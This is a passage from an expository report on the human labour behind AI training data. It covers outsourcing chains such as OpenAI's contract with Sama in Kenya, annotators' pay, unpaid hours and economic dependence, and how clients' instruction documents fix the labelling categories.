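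Both companies gave the researchers access, and the one in Sofia suggested which workers to interview. Companies with worse conditions would have had more reason to refuse, so the study is better evidence of how the layers work than of how well a typical company treats its staff. Managers and client staff interviewed elsewhere confirmed that such layers are common among annotation companies.

### Sending a question back up

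No set of instructions covers every picture, so an annotator in Buenos Aires with a doubtful case went first to a reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't settle it, the question went to the team leader, then to the quality analysts and finally to a contact person at the client. Elisabeth, the reviewer who described this routine, assumed that the client also had a hierarchy for discussing the answer. On an earlier project, she had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client rejected the work, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

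At both companies, workers with doubts about a case asked someone above them more often than they discussed it among themselves. This is reasonable up to a point, since the client knows what the software is supposed to do. Workers with tight deadlines also said that clear instructions made the job easier. But at any layer, a reviewer or analyst can settle a question by guessing what the client would want, which in effect adds a rule that the client may never hear about.

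Questions from annotators in Antananarivo could lead to changes in the instructions. Annotators took difficult trays to their team leaders, who forwarded what they couldn't answer to Automatik over Slack. Automatik's chief executive admitted that the first version of the guide didn't cover the unusual cases, so the company kept revising it and asked the annotators to redo the work. In the study's other case, annotators labelled videos of shoppers to help a second start-up detect theft. They noticed that some shoplifters hid goods in their clothes, and the start-up created a label for this because none existed.

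The annotators therefore applied the categories and also helped design them. Automatik's chief executive still called annotation "a low-value task" and saw no point in discussing it endlessly once the system worked.

### When software does the managing

Automatik rejected Amazon's platform because of poor quality. Its chief executive preferred people he could treat as "almost-employees", who would get to know the job and report problems. On a marketplace platform, where supervision is mostly automated, a worker who is unsure about a category has no team leader to ask. She can pick the most likely answer or leave the task to somebody else. Either way, the client does not find out that the instructions were unclear.

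In *Where does AI come from?* (2025), Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues compared platforms with outsourcing companies, using fieldwork in France, Madagascar and Venezuela and material from other countries. They found that on marketplace platforms, even reporting a technical fault took so much effort that workers sometimes gave up. Miceli and Posada likewise found that interfaces and performance metrics made it harder for workers to voice concerns.

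Workers do some of the missing managers' work themselves. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) describe online groups in which Venezuelans help each other find suitable tasks and work out what clients want. An 18-year-old founded one of these groups for users of the platform Microworkers. In Buenos Aires, a team leader earns a salary for giving workers much the same help.

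The lack of managers also affects how platforms deal with bad work. When Tubaro and colleagues conducted their interviews, one platform had limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in international projects, partly to make the workforce more varied and partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. The researchers blamed the quality problems mainly on power cuts, slow connections and old computers. The quota applied to everyone in the country, although a team leader could have distinguished a careless worker from one whose electricity had failed.

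Some chains combine platforms with human managers. A worker in France checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users' requests. The assistant belonged to an American technology company, which obtained the work through a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website, a Spanish subcontractor recruited workers, and a contractor in Italy managed the day-to-day work. The worker had a manager, but one several companies away from the company that had designed the assistant. The researchers call such arrangements "deep labour", by analogy with the many layers of a deep neural network.

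### Where the work goes

In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) set out to chart the companies that provide data work and content moderation on the continent. They combined information from corporate websites with what members of the African Content Moderators Union knew from their own jobs. They needed the workers' knowledge because outsourcing companies change their names and some describe themselves only as call centres. James Oyange, the Kenyan moderator who had himself expected a call-centre job, is a co-author.

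The map covers 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, one in the Middle East and one in South-East Asia. Ten of the 17 operate in Africa, and together they are present in 43 of its 55 countries. Others, such as Toloka AI, give work to Africans remotely without opening an office on the continent.

The clients are mostly North American and European, and include Google and Meta. But the researchers found client information for only seven of the firms, and some of the named clients are African, such as Standard Bank and the telephone company Vodacom. The figure of 43 countries shows how widely the firms have spread, but a country with one small office counts as much as Kenya, and many of the firms sell other services besides data work.

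French companies were sending digital work to Madagascar before the AI industry existed. Madagascar created tax-free zones for its textile industry in 1989, and French companies began using them for digital publishing and similar services soon afterwards. For a wider study of the island's data work, described in The Conversation, researchers interviewed people at 22 Parisian AI firms and ten Malagasy companies. Most of the workers had been to university and spoke French. Of the 48 companies offering digital services in the tax-free zones, French people owned 26 and Malagasy people nine, so some of the money sent from Paris to Antananarivo probably goes to French owners.

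French clients also managed the Malagasy workforce almost directly and insisted on middle managers who would look after the clients' interests. Foreigners held most of these posts, which left annotators with little chance of promotion. Team supervisors, who were usually Malagasy, earned eight to ten times as much as the people they supervised. Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli estimate a smaller gap, with managers earning about four times as much as basic data workers.

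Similar firms in Egypt serve companies in China and the Gulf, so the clients aren't always Western. Being closer to the client doesn't necessarily make a worker more secure. Tubaro and colleagues found that the French platform workers lived near their mostly French clients but had no lasting relationship with them. Malagasy employees were thousands of kilometres away, but their employers had contracts that could last for years, so their pay was steadier, and they had colleagues to learn from. Venezuelans on international platforms were far away and easily replaced. The comparison is loose, because the researchers relied mainly on online questionnaires in Latin America and on interviews in Madagascar, but it suggests that a local employer offers some protection even at the end of a long chain.

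### Why companies outsource

Clients need data in bursts. ImageNet's developers recruited more than 50,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 14 million images for the collection, which researchers used in 2012 to show what deep learning could do. No university could have employed that many people itself, or would have had work for them afterwards.

Specialisation is another reason. AI companies prefer to concentrate on designing models, while an outsourcing company can keep trained annotators and reviewers busy with orders from several clients. Automatik's supplier had "expert annotators" who dealt only with starters or only with main courses. Clients with confidential data tend to choose an outsourcing company over a platform because a known team in one office is easier to supervise than an anonymous crowd.

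Clients also need workers who speak languages their own staff don't. Labeling French speech and text requires people who know French, which helps explain why French companies looked to Madagascar. Language matters much less for labeling pictures of food or damaged cars. In Sofia, some annotators spoke so little English that Ali had to translate the client's instructions into Arabic.

All of these reasons would still apply if wages were the same everywhere, but cheap labour is part of the attraction. Tubaro and colleagues argue that AI companies also outsource to avoid responsibility for supervising low-paid workers and setting their wages, while still dictating the standards of the work. The canteen project suggests that low pay isn't always necessary to build the product. Annotation accounted for an estimated 1 to 5 per cent of the cost of an AI project at French start-ups, so doubling the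 annotation budget would have raised the total cost by at most 5 per cent. Companies that buy a lot of expert data spend far more.

Outsourcing gives the client flexibility by moving the problem of unsteady demand to the supplier, who often passes it on to the workers as uncertain income. Malagasy companies respond to changes in foreign demand with short contracts, and the company in Sofia relied on freelancers. When formal companies in Madagascar run short of people, they subcontract to businesses in the informal economy, where the workers have even less protection.

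### What OpenAI paid and what workers took home

Contracts between AI companies and their suppliers are usually secret, but *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) gives details of one between OpenAI and Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, for work done in Kenya. Billy Perrigo, a journalist, reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers.

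In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people were to label passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Quality analysts, who checked the labels, could take home up to $2 an hour.

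Sama disputed these wages and said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it wouldn't say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It also said the $12.50 had to cover all its costs, including infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the labellers and the quality analysts and team leaders assigned to them. If so, the difference between $12.50 and a labeller's take-home pay isn't all profit, because part of it goes to tax and part pays for these other staff and overheads.

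To see how much those layers might account for, suppose that ten labellers work with two quality analysts and one team leader, and that Sama bills only the labellers' time. OpenAI then pays Sama $125 an hour. If the labellers each take home $1.44 an hour, the analysts $2 and the team leader $3.74, the whole team takes home $22.14, or about 18 per cent of that. Even if all 13 people earned $3.74, the top of Sama's range, their share would be 39 per cent.

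The remaining money had to cover taxes, benefits, offices, equipment, counselling, management and any profit. It may also have covered time that Sama couldn't bill. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, enough to occupy 36 people on nine-hour shifts for about ten weeks. The contracts were due to run until late 2022, and a company that pays monthly salaries has to find other work for its staff or pay them while they are idle. Sama gave no figures for any of these items in its statement, so nobody can tell from the published numbers how much profit it made.

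The workers and Sama also disagreed about the pace. Three workers said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Since OpenAI paid by the hour, each passage would have cost it about $1.61 at Sama's figure and 45 cents at the workers' highest. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. That may well be true, but a client that pays by the hour gains from faster work even if it doesn't ask for it.

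Sama ended the arrangement in February 2022, eight months early. Both companies said that OpenAI never paid the full $200,000, and OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, while others lost their jobs. Managers told the workers that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content. The workers replied that the job had been a way to provide for their families.

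### Who answers for the work

When Perrigo asked about the workers' pay and mental health, OpenAI said Sama was responsible for both. It had understood that Sama offered individual counselling and that workers could refuse disturbing material without penalty. All four workers he interviewed described the counselling as rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed in part. OpenAI had set the task, but it knew about the conditions mainly through Sama, which it was paying to do the work.

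Sama's last project for OpenAI, a pilot, shows how hard it can be to establish even who asked for what. Sama collected 1,400 violent and sexual images for $787.50, and according to a billing document some of them fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work had begun, and that the Sama employees who dealt with OpenAI hadn't vetted the request properly. Sama dismissed staff over the matter. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such material and hadn't opened the files. Both companies may have been telling the truth, because a request can change unintentionally as it passes through several people.

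Smaller decisions can disappear in the same way. One Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous, but the document containing her question doesn't record a reply. The companies that Miceli and colleagues studied kept no record of who made each labeling decision or why. If a label later causes harm, the annotator can point to the instructions, the outsourcing company can point to the client's approval, and the client can blame the annotation. Miceli and colleagues therefore propose that every dataset come with a document stating who chose the categories, who resolved disagreements and who decided whether the labels were correct.

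Clients might not welcome such a document. An intern who was assessing the Sofia company's social impact thought clients would "prefer an outsourcing company that doesn't ask too many questions". She was guessing at their motives, but her employer's founder also doubted that clients would pay for closer attention to ethical problems.

Layers of subcontracting make responsibility harder to trace, but clients still have power over working conditions. Pidoux and colleagues cite research in which conditions at outsourcing companies improved after outsiders, particularly clients, intervened. Former moderators have also taken Meta to court over conditions at its subcontractors. French start-ups already bypass their suppliers' managers when data quality is at stake. At the one that sold theft detection, an operations officer in France held video calls with individual annotators in Madagascar who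 had made mistakes, and tested them on clips of shoplifters. The officer could also have used these calls to ask about their pay and hours.

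## What the workers earn and why they seldom refuse

Several groups of researchers have asked data workers about their pay and hours, but none could draw a random sample, because nobody keeps a list of data workers. Wages also have to be judged by local standards, since $300 a month is a very poor wage in Ohio and a fairly good one in Nairobi.

### Monthly and hourly pay

Pidoux and colleagues mapped Africa's outsourcing companies, then wrote an online questionnaire that the African Content Moderators Union sent to its network. Of the 81 people who replied, 78 were content moderators and three only labelled data. Eighteen of the moderators also did labelling. Sixty-seven respondents were out of work at the time. Nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya, and Sama was by far the most common employer. The answers therefore come mostly from former moderators in touch with a union and may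 not be typical of annotators.

Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 47 (81 per cent) earned $500 a month or less. The paper's figure of 72.4 per cent leaves out five people who earned under $100. The most common bracket was $251 to $500, below the $590 that the paper gives as Kenya's average monthly earnings.

*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) puts the average entry-level salary at Sama at $301 a month including benefits, about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. With 22 nine-hour shifts a month, that is about $1.52 an hour. A Sama annotator could still earn only roughly half the national average, so the company's critics can compare its pay with the average and its defenders can compare it with the minimum.

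In 2019 Alamo, the Buenos Aires outsourcing company, paid $1.70 an hour, which was Argentina's legal minimum wage at the time, according to Miceli and Posada. That figure is too old to show what Argentine annotators earn now.

The Egyptian platform workers surveyed by Raymond and colleagues earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the $1.01 that the report gives as Egypt's average. They spent only about 12 hours a week on platforms, so their platform earnings averaged $58.76 a month, compared with a full-time minimum wage of about $147. Nearly half of those who reported their earnings for the previous month had made less than $30, and only about 4 per cent more than $300. Payment can also be slow. Clickworker held one worker's pay from Microsoft's platform UHRS for 39 days before it reached PayPal, and the worker then had to wait until the start of the next month to receive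 it.

Data workers in the United States surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance through their employer. Independent contractors had a higher median wage than part-time employees, $20.50 an hour against $14.60, but they have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

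### Hours without pay

The American median counts only paid hours. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent received any pay for that time. More than half weren't paid for the tests that qualify people for a project. Training was unpaid for 56 per cent of contractors, but for only 10 per cent of full-time employees.

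Time limits can add to unpaid work. A rater at Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the rater was paid for five.

What a worker really earns per hour is

w·h·(1 − r) / (h + u)

where w is the hourly rate, h the hours spent on tasks, r the share of that work which the client rejects without paying, and u the unpaid hours spent waiting, searching and training. Suppose someone does 29 hours of tasks a week at $15, loses 5 per cent of the pay to rejections and spends ten more hours waiting and taking tests. Her real wage is about $10.60. If she can find only ten hours of tasks and still spends ten hours looking for them, it falls to about $7.10. A shortage of tasks therefore hurts her twice, because she has fewer paid hours and each hour of her time earns less.

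Only 22 of the American respondents had ever worked out their pay with waiting time included, and 73 per cent of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal estimated her real pay at Outlier at around $4 an hour, and an American put theirs at less than $5. These are individual guesses, but both are much lower than the rates Outlier advertised.

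In 2025, workers on Mindrift, a platform for freelance AI trainers, told the Pulitzer Center that after joining they had waited weeks or even months for tasks. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, so they earned nothing while they waited.

Salaried annotators also do unpaid work. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars. They usually worked eight to ten hours a day and sometimes 12, and all those asked about overtime pay said they got none. Companies also raised the daily target once most annotators could meet it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 65, which on a fixed salary cuts the pay per image by more than half.

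### How people come to depend on the work

Alamo's hiring policy favoured people with few other options. One of its project managers told Miceli and Posada that if an interview suggested an applicant could find a job elsewhere, "we prefer not to hire that person and hire someone else". The aim is generous, since the job goes to someone who needs it more, but the policy also gives the company a workforce that can't easily afford to leave. Their alternatives were often informal jobs in cleaning or construction, without benefits or a steady income.

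In Venezuela, people came to depend on data work because the platforms paid in dollars. Prices rose by about 3,000 per cent in 2020, so wages in bolívars quickly lost their value. Rodrigo, an information technology consultant, left his job for data work because he had no other way to earn dollars. Platform workers made between $15 and $60 a week, with an average of about $20, and they put the minimum wage at around $1 a month. An average week on a platform paid about as much as 20 months at the minimum wage. Olivia, who has diabetes, had to pay for her own insulin and feared catching Covid-19 if she worked outside her home. She said she couldn't risk losing the platform, her only source of income.

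Short contracts make a job easier to lose, because a company can let a worker go by not renewing her contract instead of dismissing her. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues how long their contracts lasted, 15 had contracts of less than three months, seven had no contract, and only 14 had contracts of more than a year. Nearly all of the shortest contracts were at Sama, as were 18 of the 20 contracts that had been renewed at least three times. According to Atkin and colleagues, people stayed in entry-level jobs at Sama for an average of 25 months, so some of them probably worked there for years without ever having a contract longer than a few months.

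A platform can close a worker's account. Platforms had at some point suspended 31 per cent of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, and 88 per cent of those received no pay while suspended. A former Outlier worker who emailed the support team about a suspension got what looked like an automated reply. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the account restored. Krista Pawloski, who worked on MTurk, said platforms keep their reasons secret to stop scammers from learning how to avoid detection, but she thought honest workers deserved to know why they had lost their income.

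A ban can also cost workers money they have already earned. The platforms that Miceli and Posada studied paid out only after a worker's balance reached a minimum of $5 to $12. Workers banned before reaching that minimum lost the money.

### Following instructions they doubt

The platforms' instructions contained threats, such as "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Since the client decides what counts as low quality, a worker who thinks the instructions are wrong has little reason to act on that opinion. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan who labelled hate speech, thought a Latin American would interpret some posts differently from the client, but he knew the client would mark his interpretation as an error.

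A worker can lose far more from a ban than she earns from a task. Suppose she earns $20 a week and would need three months to replace that income, so that losing her account would cost her about $260. If giving her own answer carries even a 1 per cent risk of a ban, the expected loss is $2.60, while a simple task pays a few cents, with nothing extra for being right. Someone with savings and another job would lose less, and could more easily risk answering honestly or skipping the task.

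Some platforms also trained workers to obey. One, which Miceli and Posada call Tasksource, put new workers through a week of unpaid online training that it called a "boot camp". Cecilia learned that she would have to think like a machine to succeed. The trainers explained that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might treat it as one. But another worker, Rodolfo, said the platform also expelled people when the client didn't like their results, even if they had followed the instructions thoroughly.

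At Alamo there was less open pressure. Some staff were uneasy about photographing their families' identity cards, and managers had to convince them that nobody would misuse the pictures. A confidentiality agreement with the client limited what the managers could explain. Most of the staff also trusted the client's judgement in doubtful cases. Miceli and Posada see economic dependence as a major cause of obedience, and the Venezuelan interviews support this. But their study had no comparison group of data workers with secure, well-paid jobs, so they can't say how much of the obedience would remain without the dependence.

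### Disturbing material

Dependence also makes it harder to turn down violent or sexual material. Employers had asked 70 per cent of respondents in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and of cats being tortured said opting out might mean getting no tasks. Sixty-two per cent of respondents had no mental health support from their employer.

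In Kenya, 63 people answered Pidoux and colleagues' question about problems at work. Fifty-four reported high emotional stress, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. These numbers are high even for a sample recruited by a union. But the survey relied on self-reports, not diagnoses, and didn't compare the workers with similar people in other jobs. It is good evidence that moderators find the work distressing, but it can't show how much illness the work causes.

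### The trial in Nairobi

The best evidence that data work helps people comes from a randomised trial at Sama, the company heavily criticised for how it paid and treated the people who did its work for OpenAI. The trial ran from 2016 to 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. Atkin and colleagues randomly divided 1,115 applicants for Sama's training programme into three groups. Most were poor young people with a high-school certificate and little formal work experience. One group of 286 got ten days of training in digital work. A second group of 548 got the training and a referral for a job at Sama, though they still had to pass the company's selection process. The other 281 got neither.

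About two and a half years later, the people offered training and a referral were earning 37 per cent more than those offered neither. Their unemployment rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the comparison group's 30 per cent. They worked 22 per cent more hours, so their hourly earnings were only about 12 per cent higher. The gain in earnings was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. The people offered training and a referral also had more savings, depended less on money from relatives and the government, and rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale.

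These averages include everyone who got a referral, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama. If the whole gain came from the jobs there, the people who took those jobs gained about twice as much as the averages show. Former Sama workers still earned more than the comparison group, which suggests that the benefits continued after they left. But the trial didn't assign people to stay or leave at random, so the more employable workers may have been the ones who left.

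Training without the referral did much less, so the gains came from the job rather than the skills. After 16 months, people in that group earned, if anything, less than those without training, perhaps because they were holding out for technology jobs they couldn't get. The men had recovered by the end of the trial, but the women hadn't.

Far fewer people in the trial's referral group answered the 16-month survey, partly because they were at work when the researchers called. Response rates were similar across groups in the final survey, so its results are more reliable. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Covid-19 restrictions began, when Sama's staff could work from home and other people's incomes had collapsed. Leaving out those interviews hardly changed the effect on earnings but reduced the gain in weekly hours from six to just under four.

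The results also apply to only one employer, Sama, which paid well above the minimum wage. Atkin and colleagues describe the work as tagging and annotating images, classifying data and building datasets, so the trial is weak evidence about full-time moderation of violent content. It also cannot show how many jobs Sama added in Nairobi, because the company would have filled its vacancies anyway. But the people who got those jobs were almost certainly better off.

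### Why people take the work

As Raymond and colleagues summarise it, the 2023 World Bank report *Working Without Borders* concludes that online gig work in general gives millions of people an income but also exposes them to economic marginalisation.

Workers have reasons besides money. Gray and Suri collected 1,729 survey responses on four platforms. Depending on the platform, between 46 and 71 per cent of workers gave money as their main motive. The others chose reasons such as learning skills, using their free time or being their own boss. Asra, who has an engineering degree and lives in Hyderabad, did tasks on MTurk while looking after her children. Her family expected her to stay at home, and the work let her earn her own money there. Lalitha, also in Hyderabad, turned down a promotion because it would have meant night and weekend shifts away from her children.

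The workers' alternatives also matter. Many of the Americans in the study were choosing between platforms and jobs in shops or restaurants, where employers may announce shifts less than a week ahead and expect people to rearrange their lives. Experienced platform workers could earn about as much as in those jobs, without the commute.

Workers who were younger, had more education or had other income were more likely to name a motive other than money. In India, people needed a computer and an internet connection to start, which excluded many of those who most needed the money. In the later Egyptian survey, 83 per cent gave financial necessity as their main motivation. The gap suggests that Gray and Suri's results depend on who had joined their four platforms, but it doesn't show that motives have changed, because the surveys used different questions.

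A preference for flexible work also doesn't show that someone is free to leave. A woman in Pennsylvania told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she worked from home while her daughter played and napped, because she couldn't afford childcare. She benefits from flexible hours, but needing them makes it hard for her to take another job. Other people do leave, and surveys of current workers tend to miss them. Justin, a stay-at-home father, tried MTurk for less than a month and found it exploitative.

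### Hopes of a career in AI

All 25 annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had a degree in engineering or technology, and more than half saw annotation as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer. Their employers encouraged this idea by including programming tests in job interviews, although none of the annotators ever needed to program at work.

Only one of the 25 had moved into data science, through online courses he had taken on his own. Most had been promoted at least once, typically to checking other people's labels after about six months, but only two had risen above senior checker. One woman had never had an annual raise at any company she had worked for, and another annotator said employers preferred beginners because they were cheaper. Managers said that annotators usually stayed for 12 to 18 months. Even so, most felt fairly positive about the work and were proud of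 their contribution to AI. The researchers, who worked at Google, found the annotators through a recruitment agency, so the sample may not be typical.

The same kind of job can therefore be a step up for a young Kenyan who has never had formal work and a disappointment for an Indian engineer. Other employers seem to have placed some value on the experience of Sama's former workers, but that is a much smaller benefit than a career in AI.

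### Better than the alternative, and still unfair

A data job can be better than the alternative and still be unfair. Atkin and colleagues compared the offer of training and a likely job with what the applicants would have had otherwise. This is the right comparison for an applicant deciding whether to accept, but any wage sufficiently above the alternative would pass that test. Suppose a woman who could otherwise earn $1 an hour does work that is worth $10 an hour to the client. Both sides gain whether she earns $1.50 or $6. A trial would find a benefit at either wage, but it couldn't show which was fair.

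The two judgements can have the same cause. A person with worse alternatives gains more from a job at any given wage and can demand less from the employer. Alamo's policy of choosing applicants with nowhere else to go would tend to produce workers who are grateful and have little bargaining power. Their satisfaction is good evidence that the job improved their lives, but it doesn't show that they received a fair share of what their work was worth.

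A common objection to higher pay is that workers would lose their jobs. Kirn Gill, who earned $14 an hour in Missouri, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he expected Telus to let him go when the state's minimum wage rose to $15. Employers can move this work elsewhere, so the objection is serious for wages, but it is much weaker against improving some of the other terms. It would cost a platform little to explain a suspension or to pay out money a worker had honestly earned before a ban. Paying for waiting time would cost more, but it would give the company a reason to stop recruiting people it has no tasks for.

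## How task instructions fix the categories

Data workers who can't risk losing an account have little reason to argue with a client, so whoever writes their instructions largely decides what the labels will be. The instructions set out the categories and how to apply them. They can be a few lines in an email or a long PDF with pictures, and most platform workers get no other training.

In their study of Alamo and three platforms in Venezuela, Miceli and Posada analyzed 210 of these documents. Some came from Alamo and platform workers, and the researchers found others online. They examined which categories recurred, what the examples showed and what the writers had taken for granted. They then compared their reading with 55 interviews, most of them with data workers, and with their own experience of trying the tasks.

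### What the documents contain

The main part of an instruction document is the list of categories. Workerhub, one of the three platforms, usually gave workers between two and a dozen. Tasksource, which prepared data for self-driving cars, often had dozens in several groups, with labels such as "police car" and "ambulance" under "cars". Workers can choose only from the list. If a client asks whether a headline is sensationalist and allows only "yes" or "no", a worker cannot record that it is slightly sensationalist.

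Definitions narrow the choice further. A social media company had workers label posts as "building awareness" only if they informed people about a brand, a product or something similar, though in ordinary English the phrase might also describe a post about a disease or a war. Praise for a restaurant's food and karaoke counted, but merely mentioning a meal there didn't. This definition makes sense for a company interested in advertising, but the same labels would mislead a researcher who later used them to study political campaigns.

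Examples can narrow a category without anyone intending it. In one list, the examples of a "mail truck" were all United States Postal Service vehicles, so a worker who saw another country's post van had to guess. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, so Spanish-speaking workers had to label Spanish as foreign.

Most documents also contain rules for awkward cases, and some are very exact. Tasksource's workers had to cancel any laser scan of a street in which the points had shifted enough to make an object look 0.3 metres too large. They had to check the whole scene for this before starting, because the client wouldn't pay for work on a faulty scan. Other rules require more guesswork. Workers who sorted search queries learned that "apple" might mean the fruit, the computer brand or the music company. They were to consider only the dominant meaning unless they had a compelling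 reason not to. The example referred to the United States, and a word's dominant meaning may be different in Venezuela.

Finally, the instructions include threats of bans and lost pay. One document contains both such a threat and an assurance that the client values workers' "individual opinion". The two statements are compatible only if the worker's opinion matches the client's. Miceli and Posada use "predefined truth value" to mean an answer that the client has fixed as correct before the worker sees the item. A client can't do this item by item, or it wouldn't need workers, but a rule can settle thousands of answers at once. Dean, an engineer at a German company that orders labelled images, defined bad data in the same way: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

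The labelling software usually contains the same list of labels as the instructions, often as a drop-down menu. None of the three platforms let workers change a label or suggest a new one. Some commercial tools let the project's owner give workers that permission, but the researchers saw this happen on only one of Alamo's projects. Workerhub's screen showed an accuracy score, earnings and the time spent on each task, which gave workers a reason to answer quickly. Clickrating, the third platform, had room for comments.

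Many of the workers read little English, the language of most instructions. Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, kept making mistakes with bathrooms because the client's list used a different name for what she called a shower. Workers used Google Translate and wrote guides for each other in Spanish, with translated definitions and extra examples, so some of them were following a text that the client had never seen. Clients also revised their instructions, sometimes late. In a task called "How dirty is this image/video", workers received videos while the instructions still covered only pictures.

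### Categories that didn't fit

One client wanted workers to sort faces by race for facial recognition software. Workers had to choose one of six options: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. Many of the Latin Americans whom Miceli and Posada interviewed said these categories made no sense to them. The options overlap, since Indians are Asian and many Latin Americans are white or black, and most black people in Latin America are not African American. "Ambiguous" was only for faces whose race the worker couldn't identify, so choosing it still implied that the face had a correct category.

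Miceli and Posada trace such lists to the groups that American law protects from discrimination. They think the client's priority was to avoid legal trouble in the United States, since the categories left out caste and economic class, which matter more elsewhere. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the documents, not from anything this client told them.

In another task, workers marked faces as "Male", "Female" or "Other". The instructions reserved "Other" for boxes with no face in them, which were mistakes by the software that had drawn the boxes. It was not an option for people who are neither male nor female. If a worker saw a face and couldn't tell, the instructions gave her no option except to guess. The finished dataset would then label that face "male" or "female", with no record of her doubt.

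Gonzalo, the Venezuelan who expected the client to mark his judgments of hateful posts as wrong, gave "kick the latinos out" as an example of a post he thought the client wouldn't consider hateful. The instructions included many examples, but the posts he had to judge were seldom as simple. Another hate speech task on the same platform defined the term as any negativity towards a group with a protected attribute, which should cover that post. So American law alone can't explain the client's reading. Gonzalo may also have misjudged what the client would accept, and he had no easy way to ask.

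The last case comes from a street-labelling task. At first, workers were to label people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge as pedestrians, but the instructions didn't cover people lying down. The client later added a label, "pedestrian lying down", for people lying on benches or lying or sitting on the ground. Miceli and Posada conclude that the client had forgotten that some people sleep in the street. Before the change, one worker might have labelled a sleeping man as a pedestrian while another left him out. If enough workers had left such people out, a car trained on the data could have failed to recognise them. The study doesn't establish that this happened, or who noticed the gap.

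### Damaged cars, a petrol station and faces

In their earlier study, Miceli and colleagues watched annotators work in Sofia and Buenos Aires and described three projects in detail. In one, which used pictures of damaged cars, the client sent step-by-step instructions with example images and supplied its own software. An annotator picked the damaged part, such as a door or a tyre, from a sidebar, drew a polygon around the damage, then recorded its type and severity. When annotators disagreed too often, Ali, their project manager, called them into the office to work through the pictures together.

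Eva, the company's founder, said that labelling problems came mostly from people understanding the requirements differently, and rarely from laziness. It isn't obvious where a scratch ends or how bad it is, so she invested in what she called "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The client considered its labels a trade secret and wouldn't let the researchers publish them. If the pictures were for an insurance app, as Eva believed, the boundary between slight and severe damage could affect a driver's payout, but drivers couldn't look it up.

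The petrol station project was unusual because the client supplied no categories. A large Argentine company had given the same job to several outsourcing companies, intending to hire the best one. The team in Buenos Aires had to count and classify the vehicles in a video of a petrol station. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst began watching the first hour of footage, and after a few minutes some of them had lost count. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as these appeared. They couldn't decide whether an SUV was a car, or whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

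The team had more freedom than annotators normally get, and they didn't enjoy it. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said they weren't used to such ambiguity. Nati, the quality analyst, explained how they dealt with it: "We try to guess what the client would value the most". Miceli and Posada describe what seems to be the same project, and add that the client wanted the vehicle names in "neutral Spanish", without Argentine expressions. The team spent a long time discussing which words the client would consider neutral.

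In the third project, annotators in Sofia labelled pictures for a local company that was developing facial recognition for mobile phones. The pictures were like those on anyone's phone, including selfies, a couple and a child holding a cat. The annotators drew a box around each face and recorded the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". There was no Arab or Middle Eastern category, although the annotators came from the Middle East. The age groups overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be either a child or an adult.

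Yet Ali couldn't see why the researchers found this difficult. "It's not difficult, it's easy!" he said, and pointed to the client's email, which contained all the categories. To show how he recognised a woman over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes. None of the annotators had asked him any questions about the project. Eva considered it one of her company's more controversial jobs, but said that when in doubt they would follow the client's interpretation.

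The team that classified vehicles argued about SUVs, while the team in Sofia that guessed strangers' ethnicity from photographs saw nothing to discuss. The obvious difference is that the Sofia team had a list of categories. But the teams were also made up of different people, and some of the Sofia annotators had a poor grasp of the language they used with the researchers, so their silence may have had other causes too.

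### Symbolic power and the dispositif

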